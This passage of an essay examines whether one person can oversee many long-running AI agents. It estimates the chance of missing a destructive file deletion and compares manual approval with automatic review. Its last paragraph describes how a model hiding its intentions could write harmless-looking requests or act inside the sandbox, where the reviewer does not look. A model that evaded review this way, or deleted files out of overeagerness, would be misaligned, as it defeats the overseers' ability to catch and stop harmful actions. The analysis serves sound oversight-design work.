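One objection is that nobody can watch many agents at once. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, writes that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Long tasks are also becoming more common. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web, requests for tasks estimated to take eight hours or more increased nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

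Suppose one person checks ten agents in turn, for a minute each. An agent that deletes 400 files in two minutes has a 70% chance of starting and finishing while the person is looking at the others. In that case, even perfect controls would not help the person stop it.

Herrmann accepts that users won't have the capacity or time to oversee every process in detail, and concludes that they should intervene only occasionally. Users then need a way to know when to intervene. If the ten agents together take 10,000 actions an hour, and OpenAI's sample is typical, manual approval would produce a request every five seconds. Automatic review would reduce that to three an hour, which one person can consider properly.

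But the person then depends on the automatic reviewer to pass on the right three. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent did something harmful out of overeagerness. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.
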